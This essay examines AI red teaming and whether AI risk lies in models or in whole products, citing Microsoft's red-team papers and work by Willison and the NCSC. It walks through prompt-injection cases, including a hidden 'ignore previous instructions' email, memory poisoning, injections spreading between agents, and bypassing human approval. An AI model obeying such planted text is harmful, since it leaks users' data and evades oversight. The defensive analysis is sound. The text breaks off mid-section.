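# Why security red-teamers argue that AI risk is a property of whole products

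## The claim and the reasoning behind it

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI product to find out how it can go wrong. The method has long been used in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines it as an exercise in which people or automated systems act as an adversary and attack an organisation's technology to find its vulnerabilities. Some teams use a wider definition that includes testers playing ordinary users who run into a failure without meaning any harm. Many red-teamers hold that the risk of an AI product belongs to the whole product and can't be determined by examining only the AI model inside it.

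A model here is the trained network alone, reached through a bare interface that takes input and returns output. A product is the model together with everything it runs with: the developer's standing instructions, the data it reads, the tools it can operate, its permissions and filters, other software, and users. Practitioners often call this a "system". If the model takes actions through tools, often over many steps, the product is an agent.

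### An assistant that summarises email

Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. Its paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), explains its terms using a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The scammer needs the user's email address but no access to the product. When the user asks for a summary, the product passes the scammer's message to the model along with everything else. The model treats the hidden text as a command and includes the link in the summary. A user who clicks on it may lose private data or install malware.

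This is prompt injection, which is text or other input that makes a model depart from what the product's developer intended. The injection here is indirect because the scammer hid it in material that the model reads. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce content the model's developer trained it to refuse. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people confuse the two. He says developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking often ignore it, because they think a rude or dangerous answer from a chatbot would embarrass the model vendor and not them.

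In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, explains why the model obeys the scammer by comparing the problem with an older attack on databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Developers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database engine never reads a visitor's input as an instruction, which works because the engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the developer's sentences and the scammer's. Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C thinks such measures make an attack less likely but don't remove the flaw, and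 calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can cause it to misuse.

The weakness in the email case is in the model, but it isn't enough to cause harm by itself, so Bullwinkel and colleagues record weakness and impact separately. Willison says a product must meet three conditions at once for data theft to occur: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can write, and some way to send information out. The email assistant meets all three if a link the user clicks counts as a way to send information out, as Willison says it does. Removing any one condition prevents that theft, though the model remains just as easy to fool. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability between 2023 and 2025, and reports that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way information could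 be sent out.

### From one model to many products

The general argument starts from the fact that one model is used in many products, each of which exposes it to different inputs. A writing aid may see only what its own user types, while an email assistant reads messages from anyone. Products also differ in what they let the model do, from drafting a paragraph to issuing a refund. Testing the model on its own can measure how often it obeys hostile text under the conditions of the test, but not how often hostile text will arrive or what will happen when the model obeys, because both depend on the product built around it.

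Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model carries more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They add that an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product, while a tester who ignores the databases, input filters and cloud services around the model will miss flaws that have nothing to do with AI.

Security engineers would recognise this reasoning. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want to make AI red teaming part of security red teaming, though others want to keep the two apart. They observe that attackers go for the weakest link and do not care whether it is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". They also point out that components that are each secure can interact to form a vulnerable whole, so a good result for the model does not show that the product is secure.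 Another of their points gets less attention but matters as much here. A secure whole can be built from insecure components if the right controls surround them, so a bad result for the model does not show that the product is insecure.

### How strong a claim?

The claim that AI risk is a property of whole products can mean two things. The weaker version is that testing a model is not enough to establish a product's risk. The stronger version is that risk is not a property of models at all, so it is a mistake to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the product and its setting.

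The best-known text arguing the strong version of this claim comes from outside security. *AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) has an absolute title, but it argues that safety depends largely on context, which the model often lacks. Its main example is phishing. An email urging someone to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email, and the malice is in the attachment. Because the model does not have the attachment, it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

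The essay is milder than its title. It allows "a few exceptions", including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call red teaming models useless. Their argument is about misuse, where a person uses a working model for a bad purpose, and they say it applies "less strongly" to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. They do not explain why, but the email assistant suggests a reason. Its model receives the hostile instruction in its input, so a better model could in principle decline to follow it, whereas the phisher's model lacks the facts it would need to refuse. The essay therefore supports the red-teamers' claim less strongly than its title suggests, at least for prompt injection.

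Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is hard to dispute and compatible with the modest claim.

The more recent *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strong claim. It draws on the study of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In that tradition, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how components interact, and accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The paper's "system" is also much larger than a product, since it includes companies, incentives and regulation, and the paper lists red teaming among the narrowly technical practices it criticizes as inadequate. Yet it still says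 that good results on model-level tests are necessary for responsible design. It denies that such results are enough to establish safety, and a red-teamer who holds only the modest claim would agree.

### A worked illustration

The model and the design each affect the risk, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose a model obeys 1% of the hostile instructions it reads and, unrealistically, that each attempt is independent. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts at 1%, that chance is about 63%. If the model is improved until it obeys only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%.

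If the model stays the same but the product can no longer send data out, the chance of theft by that route is zero, whether the model's failure rate is 1% or 0.1%. The design change rules out the theft that better training only made less likely, without anyone having to know the failure rate.

An attack success rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of attempts achieve the attacker's goal, is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. The organisers let attackers see the whole conversation, which a scammer writing to a stranger would not see.

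Independence is the weak assumption, because real attackers learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with an attack revised over up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows four of the seven agents. Its middle column applies the formula above to the fixed injection's success rate.

| Model in the agent | Fixed injection | Prediction for 64 independent attempts | Measured with adaptation |
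| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The adapting attacker did far better against GPT-5.5 than the formula for repeated luck predicts, and worse against Sonnet 5, presumably because every variation failed on many tasks while attacks on others succeeded easily. The ranking also reversed. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 on the fixed injection, but was about twice as vulnerable after adaptation. Anyone who tests a model with a fixed list of attacks may therefore misjudge even the model's own share of the risk. The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends partly on the product. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker who has to refine an attack will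 leave a trail of them.

The zero in the illustration also needs some caution because it covers only one route for stealing data. Willison thinks the possible routes are almost limitless, since any tool that can load an image or make a web request can carry stolen data. Closing every route would still not prevent harm that doesn't involve sending data out, such as a false statement in a summary. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application.

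Developers who run large products rely on both training and design. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks the company knows of that try to steal information from ChatGPT conversations fail because safety training makes the model refuse. For the rest, the product checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party and, if so, asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks each layer stops, but it describes one attack, reported in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts more emphasis on design. It tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

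### Flaws that travel with the model

The main objection to this view is that products share models, and so share their flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliance on a few models creates "single points of failure", because a fault in one model that powers applications in healthcare, finance and education can spread to all of them. The report adds that separately developed models may also share weaknesses. The attack data partly support this. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attacks succeeded on all seven agents in 284 of the 1,024 tasks (28%), although the researchers had optimised the attacks on each agent separately. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

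If weaknesses spread this way, it makes sense to look for them in the model itself. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) isolates the moments in an agent's work when a weakness in the model appears, and tests the model there without simulating everything the agent does. It found that models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not. A company could use such a result to choose a model before building its product.

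The objection is stronger when people outside the developer have the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users of such a model can trivially switch off any external filter and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Publication is also irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Theft, which Sinha and colleagues list among the risks of AI systems, would have much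 the same effect, since the thief could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

This seems to me​

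## What Microsoft's red team found in its own products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time. The team's January 2025 paper draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants that work inside other software.

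About three quarters of the products Microsoft's red team tested had other software around the model, and the rest were models on their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues sometimes contrast a "system" with a model, but they also use the word for anything they test, including a model on its own, so their remarks about "AI systems" are not always about whole products.

The percentages show what the team tested, not where it found flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't list the products, explain how Microsoft chose them or count the flaws in each group. They offer the judgement of experienced testers, backed by a handful of worked examples.

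### Starting from the harm

The team describes every attack or failure under five headings. The system is whatever the team is testing. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user. The actor's methods are what security engineers call tactics, techniques and procedures. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

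The team plans its tests from impact, the last stage of an attack. Testers first ask what harm could follow, given what the product can do and where people use it, and then work backwards to the routes an attacker might take. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to produce a useful finding than starting from a favourite attack. It also makes testers consider the product from the beginning, since they can't work out the harm without knowing where the product is used.

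Knowing the model still helps testers choose their attacks. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of characters, so hiding instructions in base64 would not work against it. When the team tested Phi-3, a series of Microsoft language models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this ability may also make a model easier to jailbreak. Testers can find out whether a model reads base64 and how well it follows instructions before anyone has built a product with it.

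### Cheap attacks

One of the paper's eight lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient measures how a model's output would change if its input changed slightly. An attacker with full access to the model can compute gradients repeatedly, adjusting the input each time, until the model produces the output they want. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods, such as prompts they wrote by hand, often worked as well as these gradient-based attacks and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks also need a lot of computing power and a level of access that most commercial products don't give outsiders.

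The lesson adapts a slogan from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved optimised attacks. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Among these tricks, Bullwinkel and colleagues mention cropping, masking and stretched logos.

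Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove attackers never compute gradients. Their sample held only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would have excluded any page optimised well enough to convince the detector that it was harmless. The data also come from a phishing detector, months before the release of ChatGPT. For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on their own experience and on the observation that handmade jailbreaks circulate more widely on online forums than optimised ones. They give no success rates for either kind.

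Even if the lesson is right, it does not show that risk is a property of the whole product, because a jailbreak written by hand takes little effort but still targets the model. The argument about products also needs the premise that Apruzzese and colleagues printed on their conference poster: "Real attackers attack ML systems (not ML models)!"

Their example is Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers can block most attacks, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter also doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may not learn what exposed a message as spam. An attack that fools the deep-learning model in a laboratory might never reach it on Facebook. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same warning about generative AI, but they don't describe any attack that beat a model and then failed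 against the product built on it.

### Holes in the ordinary software

The paper gives better evidence for the opposite warning, that testers who look only at the model will miss real vulnerabilities. In one operation, the red team examined a video-processing AI application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video files. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests, including to internal addresses the outsider can't reach directly. An attacker could potentially gain access to internal resources and greater privileges by uploading a malicious video file.

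Prompting the model would not have exposed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access, so a later flaw of the same kind should do less damage. The same thing could happen in a video service with no AI, so someone could object that this isn't really an AI risk, but that distinction doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether the application is safe to use.

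The paper's other example comes from outside Microsoft. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that an eavesdropper could partly read the encrypted replies of AI assistants. An assistant usually sends its reply token by token, so the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message, so an eavesdropper can work out how many characters each token has. The researchers trained a language model to turn these lengths back into sentences, using each recovered sentence as a clue to the next. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 55%.

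Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this as an attack that exploits no weakness in the model and that only safer transmission can stop. A survey of 16 services by Weiss and colleagues supports this. They found ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot vulnerable but did not mark GitHub's Copilot as vulnerable, although it also ran on GPT-4. The model contributes to the leak by producing text one token at a time, and its predictable style made the decoding easier, but a developer could stop the leak without changing the model.

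In one operation, the red team used prompt injections to learn about a product's internals and then to produce code, which they ran to extract users' private data. The injections exploited the model, but the attack worked only because the code could also run in the product and reach the data.

### The five case studies

The paper's case studies give the model a larger part than its advice about whole systems would suggest.

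| What the team tested | Weakness it named | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that reads images and text | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| A state-of-the-art language model | Insufficient safety training | A user falls for a scam |
| A chatbot, with testers playing users in distress | Improper safety training | Damage to a user's mental health |
| An image generator | Model bias | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |
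| A video-processing application | Server-side request forgery | An attacker gains privileges |

In four of the five cases, the weakness listed is in the model, and only the video application has a conventional software flaw. In the first case, the model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image. They sent the image directly to the model's interface, not through a finished product. In the scam case, they connected the model to speech software themselves, as a criminal might. Designing Microsoft's own assistants better would not have prevented this, because the attacker builds the product.

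The test of the image generator came close to measuring the model alone. The testers wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. There was no attacker, and the weakness would have been the same in any product that passed such prompts to the model unchanged.

The five cases were chosen to show a range of harms, so they don't show how often the model is at fault. But in all four cases with a model weakness, the harm comes from the text or images the model produces, while the software flaw in the fifth leads to a break-in. When the output is itself harmful, as with illegal content, the rest of the product contributes less to the harm. It still matters who uses the product, because a chatbot's bad answers to people in distress do damage only if such people use it.

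### Where the paper puts prompt injection

Prompt injection is an exception to this pattern. It can lead to theft or a break-in, as conventional flaws do, but Bullwinkel and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under "model-level weaknesses" because models struggle to tell instructions from data, the same reason David C gave. When Microsoft announced the paper, it kept this classification and put the outdated video component under existing security risks.

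Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend defences in both the system and the model, such as cleaning up input before the model reads it and training the model to prioritise some instructions over others. Like David C, they expect these measures to reduce the risk but not eliminate it. They say developers must therefore assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information the input contains.

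This advice explains the practical appeal of the strong claim that risk is not a property of models at all. A developer who assumes the worst of every model can stop comparing models and concentrate on what the product lets the model read and do. But the advice rests on the belief that models share a flaw which training can reduce but not remove, so it would make little sense if models had no bearing on risk. The paper therefore counts against the strong claim, though it fits the modest one well.

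### From assistants to agents

In April 2025 the team turned to agents with *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in which Bryan, Severi and colleagues list the ways agents can fail. Microsoft says the list draws on tests of its own agents, consultation across the company and interviews with outside developers. The list separates failures that are new with agents from known ones that agents make more likely or more damaging. Indirect prompt injection is among the known ones, and Bryan and colleagues call it potentially the most significant failure for agents. They left out failures that agents simply inherit from their models, so the list doesn't show how much of an agent's risk comes from the model.

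They also ran a small experiment that comes closer to separating the two. They built an email assistant that used GPT-4o and could store information from messages for later use, then tested whether a hostile message could corrupt that memory. The attack succeeded in 4 cases out of 10. It failed in the others because the assistant did not check its memory before replying. When the testers changed the product's standing instructions to encourage that check, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

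The model was the same in both rounds, so its tendency to obey planted instructions cannot explain the difference. A well-meaning developer might also make the same change to get better replies. Ten emails is a very small sample, and the assistant was a test rig, not a product on sale. The result is still persuasive because the testers could see why the early attacks had failed, and the new instruction removed that obstacle.

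Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* followed in June 2026, after 12 months of red teaming deployed agents. It adds seven kinds of failure:

- Compromised outside components, such as plugins or prompt templates, whose wording changes what the agent does.
- Abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and of similar plugin systems.
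- Hostile instructions in what an agent sees on a screen.
- Instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal.
- Material early in a session that biases the agent's later steps.
- An agent that claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another agent that believes it.
- Disclosure of the agent's tools and internal design.

The same behaviour can matter more in one product than in another. Microsoft says that when a simple chatbot reveals its instructions, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation, but when an agent does, an attacker learns which tools are available to misuse. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details.

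The testers most consistently exploited ways to get past human approval. Microsoft lists this among the problems that model-level evaluation alone will not reveal, along with false claims between agents and the contamination of long sessions. Whether one agent checks another's identity depends on how developers connected them, so testing the model can't reveal it. In a contaminated session, neither the hostile material nor any later step looks clearly wrong by itself, so the testers have to follow the whole task. Most of the products they examined could not detect such a pattern.

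This account of what a narrow model test would miss is reasonable, but Microsoft doesn't report running such tests on the same models and finding nothing. At least four of the new categories also involve hostile instructions that reach the model by a new route, such as a plugin's description or a picture. The product creates these routes, but the team had already identified the tendency to follow such instructions as a weakness of the model.

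The update also leaves out how many agents Microsoft tested and how often each attack worked. Microsoft says only that its testers saw injection and memory poisoning at "high" frequency and failures of human approval at "very high" frequency. The update's exact counts are for other software, including 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025 and 512 that an audit found in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, shortly after its launch in January 2026.

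In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues predicted that developers would largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they had done with buffer overflows through safer design and several layers of defence. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, sometimes letting an attacker take control. The update, seventeen months later, allows an early check on this prediction. Microsoft's testers still found indirect injection the most reliable way into an agent.

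The forecast had no deadline, so it may still come true. But the comparison seems too optimistic, because a program can check whether data will fit in the space available, and there is no equally simple way to check whether a model will treat a sentence as a command.

Agents that interact can also spread an attack to one another. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of people. In one test, a hostile message passed through all six agents in a group, and each disclosed private data. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

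Microsoft Research says that no one could reproduce such attacks by testing agents in isolation. That is true of how the attacks spread and of their cost, more than 100 model calls charged to the victims. But it also says the vulnerability is behavioural, because agents follow instructions from their peers, and a tester could check for that by sending the message to one agent.

The choice of model can matter a lot within a fixed setting. Microsoft reports that in a simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and some smaller models were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. In the agent network, even GPT-5 struggled. The two results involve different models and different attacks, so they don't show that models that are safe in the marketplace become vulnerable in the network. To separate the effect of the model from that of the product, testers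 would have to run the same attacks on one model alone and then on a finished product built around it. Microsoft reports no such comparison in any of this work.

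## What reviews of published red teaming found

Microsoft can describe only its own practice, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what other red teams had made public. It compared six exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and examined the comments that companies, campaign groups and individuals sent when NIST, the US standards institute, asked for advice on AI red teaming.

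### Six exercises with little in common

The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models that visitors attacked at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Bing Chat was a finished product, though some of Microsoft's early work on it was open-ended experimentation with the underlying model. Some teams ran one round of tests, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones, such as the national security risks that Anthropic had experts examine for Claude 2.

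Testers don't always try many different things, even when they are given a broad aim to encourage it. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, and DEF CON visitors were allowed only one task. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues warn that more complicated attacks may go untested. These testers also reached the models only through an API, the interface that other programs use. Someone with 40 minutes and only an API can't plant a message in an inbox and wait for an email assistant to read it. Expert teams had much longer, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release.

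All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led a company to decide against releasing its model. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one produced a full public dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Companies withheld other details because they considered them too sensitive. None published the full cost of the work, and it was often hard to tell whether the fixes had worked. The reviewers still don't dismiss the method, because each exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

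### What the 104 papers tested

Feffer and colleagues found papers by searching for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak". Searching for "jailbreak" brings in papers about attacks on a model's refusals, so the survey can't show what share of all AI security research is about models alone.

The reviewers sorted the papers by kind of risk. Sixty-nine dealt with "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as they do with hate speech. Another 19 dealt with "consentive" risks, such as leaked private information or text for phishing, which the reviewers consider unacceptable in any context. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. The reviewers think the field spends too much effort on the dissentive kind.

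Narayanan and Kapoor's line between harms that depend on context and harms that don't is less clear than it looks. Phishing is their main example of a harm that depends on context, but leaks of private information depend on it too. An email assistant has to show private messages to their owner and must not send them to a scammer. The text could be identical in both cases, and only the product's design determines who receives it.

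The papers also differed on what an attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could corrupt the training data or run the model privately. The survey includes a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues on attacking real applications through indirect prompt injection, but the reviewers list it with work on poisoned data. *Against the Achilles' Heel* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 120 papers and includes the risks of agents, but it too organises attack strategies around the capabilities of language models.

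Feffer and colleagues found that the proposed remedies were also mostly changes to the model. Researchers and companies usually suggested more training, and rarely or never mentioned monitoring inputs and outputs or declining to deploy a model in some settings. This is some of the review's best evidence that the field neglects the rest of the product.

One case counts against treating risk as a property of whole products, because the same flaw appeared in two companies' models and so was not the result of one product's design. Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in the terms of use only after the paper was published. Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

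### "Security theater" and the question bank

Feffer and colleagues subtitled their 2024 review "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theater means measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. The review criticizes the habit of offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety, but it doesn't call all red teaming theater, and it accepts that companies may use the practice effectively in private. An October 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition didn't specify which flaws testers should look for, who should take part or how they should report the results.

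The reviewers wrote a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test, to make such exercises more precise. The first question is what the team is testing, including the version of the model, any extra training it has had, the safeguards already in place and the stage of development. Later questions cover the threat model (who might attack, what they want and what resources they have), whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, who will see the report, and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

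These questions would prevent some confusion. A model may give very different results with an input filter than without one, and readers can't tell which version was tested if the report names only the model. But the questions about what is under test don't cover the data the system reads or the tools it can use, so a team could answer them all for an email assistant without mentioning that strangers can write to it.

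The paper mainly criticizes published red teaming for being vague. By its own account it focuses on model-level evaluation, so it only indirectly supports the claim that risk is a property of whole products. A precise threat model has to specify who can reach the model and what they would gain, and both depend on the product. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) goes further in requiring precision. It treats red teaming as a way to estimate a quantity, which testers must first define using a threat model that includes probabilities. Without that definition, two attack success rates may not measure the same thing.

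The comments to NIST give more direct support. OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association, among others, asked the agency to distinguish red teaming of a model from red teaming of a system, which includes the data infrastructure and user interface. OpenAI said it would test ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the model stayed the same. Retesting would make little sense if the model were the only source of risk. But this is a statement of policy, and the reviewers' description of OpenAI's comment includes no example of a flaw that such a test found.

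### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, three of the review's five authors, published another paper on the subject with four others in 2025. In it, Sinha and colleagues argue explicitly that testers must red-team AI systems "as systems, not as AI models", and that AI red teaming should become a specialised part of cybersecurity.

The security red-teamers who make this argument draw on a comparison of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. The cybersecurity papers covered more stages of a professional engagement. None of the AI papers reported planning, in which testers and their client agree on goals and limits. They also didn't report scanning for ways in, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software.

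Part of this contrast probably comes from how researchers label their work, since they are likely to call a paper AI red teaming only if it attacks an AI component. Academics who test jailbreaks also have no client to agree on rules with. AI red teams do sometimes find conventional exploits, even though these papers don't include any. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, reported one that involved outdated video software.

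Sinha and colleagues draw on what they call "a recent systematic review", which six of the seven also wrote. The 2024 review, the comparison and the 2025 argument therefore come from overlapping groups centred on Carnegie Mellon University and should not count as three independent findings.

The argument relies on the principles described earlier, about weakest links and about how parts combine. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the first, and older work on dependable computing and software-controlled machinery for the second. These ideas are well established in engineering, but the paper doesn't test them on an AI product. Microsoft's memory experiment comes closer, because a harmless-looking instruction made an attack more likely to succeed. Even there, part of the problem was the model's tendency to follow planted text.

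One criticism of jailbreak research is that researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could get the same material more easily, such as through a web search. If so, even a very successful jailbreak may add little risk.

Their opponents hold that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own methods. Some want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Others fear that cybersecurity's rules would hold the field back while it is changing quickly. For this view, Sinha and colleagues cite a blog post from TrojAI, an AI security company, which the Cloud Security Alliance also published as *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*. TrojAI is not a disinterested opponent, since its post urges organisations to invest in AI red teaming.

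CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes a better version of the objection. Its *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* argues that attacking a model with prompts and conducting a traditional cybersecurity exercise need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* compares the practice to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes the other side. Its *AI Red Teaming* places the practice within established methods for testing software, which engineers have used for more than forty years, and warns AI evaluators against reinventing them.

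Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers don't care which they exploit. This goes too far, because defenders still need different repairs for each. They also write that AI failures can be hard to predict or explain and that many have no known fix, while a small change to the code often repairs conventional software. For example, Microsoft's engineers could update their video software, but they have no equivalent update for prompt injection.

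Elsewhere, the paper gives a better answer to the worry that cybersecurity has no place for permanent flaws. Cybersecurity already deals with flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection. The advice on prompt injection is much the same. This is a good argument for testing the AI and the software together, but it doesn't show that the same people need to do both jobs or that one organisation should handle every report.

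Other supporters of testing whole systems disagree with them about disclosure. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want cybersecurity's experience to guide AI red teams, but they also support dedicated centres for reporting AI flaws, because flaws may transfer between models and between systems. Companies and agencies would subscribe to reports by tag, so Meta might follow reports tagged "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models. Tagging reports by model is useful because some flaws recur across products that use the same model.

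### Where the system ends

The advocates also mean different things by "system". Bullwinkel and colleagues mean whatever the team is testing, which may be a model alone. Sinha and colleagues mean one or more models and the software around them. Majumdar and colleagues include every stage of the system's life (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and the society in which people use it.

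Testers who followed Sinha and colleagues would attack an email assistant's model, permissions and mail software. Majumdar and colleagues would have them start before anyone wrote the code, by asking whether the company needed AI to summarise email. When the company shut the assistant down, the testers would ask what happened to the stored messages and to the people who depended on it. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a return to the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge a plan's assumptions, not just attack a finished product.

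A wider boundary for red teaming includes harms that involve no attacker. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticises the security tradition for treating harm as something hostile people inflict, and so overlooking ordinary users' everyday experiences. Microsoft's image generator, which reinforced gender stereotypes without any attack, is an example. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, traces public red teaming partly to military and computer security and partly to public concerns such as hacking and content moderation. The disagreement partly reflects this history, since people who start from security tend to look for ways to break into a system, while people who start from content moderation have more reason to ask who is harmed.

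Majumdar and colleagues define a system much more broadly than a security engineer would. If the system includes society, hardly anyone could deny that risk belongs to it, because every harm happens somewhere inside it. But the claim then gives a tester much less idea of where to look. They offer a framework and recommendations but no results from trying them on a product, and they concede that lessons from cybersecurity "may not hold" for AI. They also keep model testing as a separate level whose findings should shape the wider assessment, so their definition still leaves the model with risks of its own.

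### What never gets published

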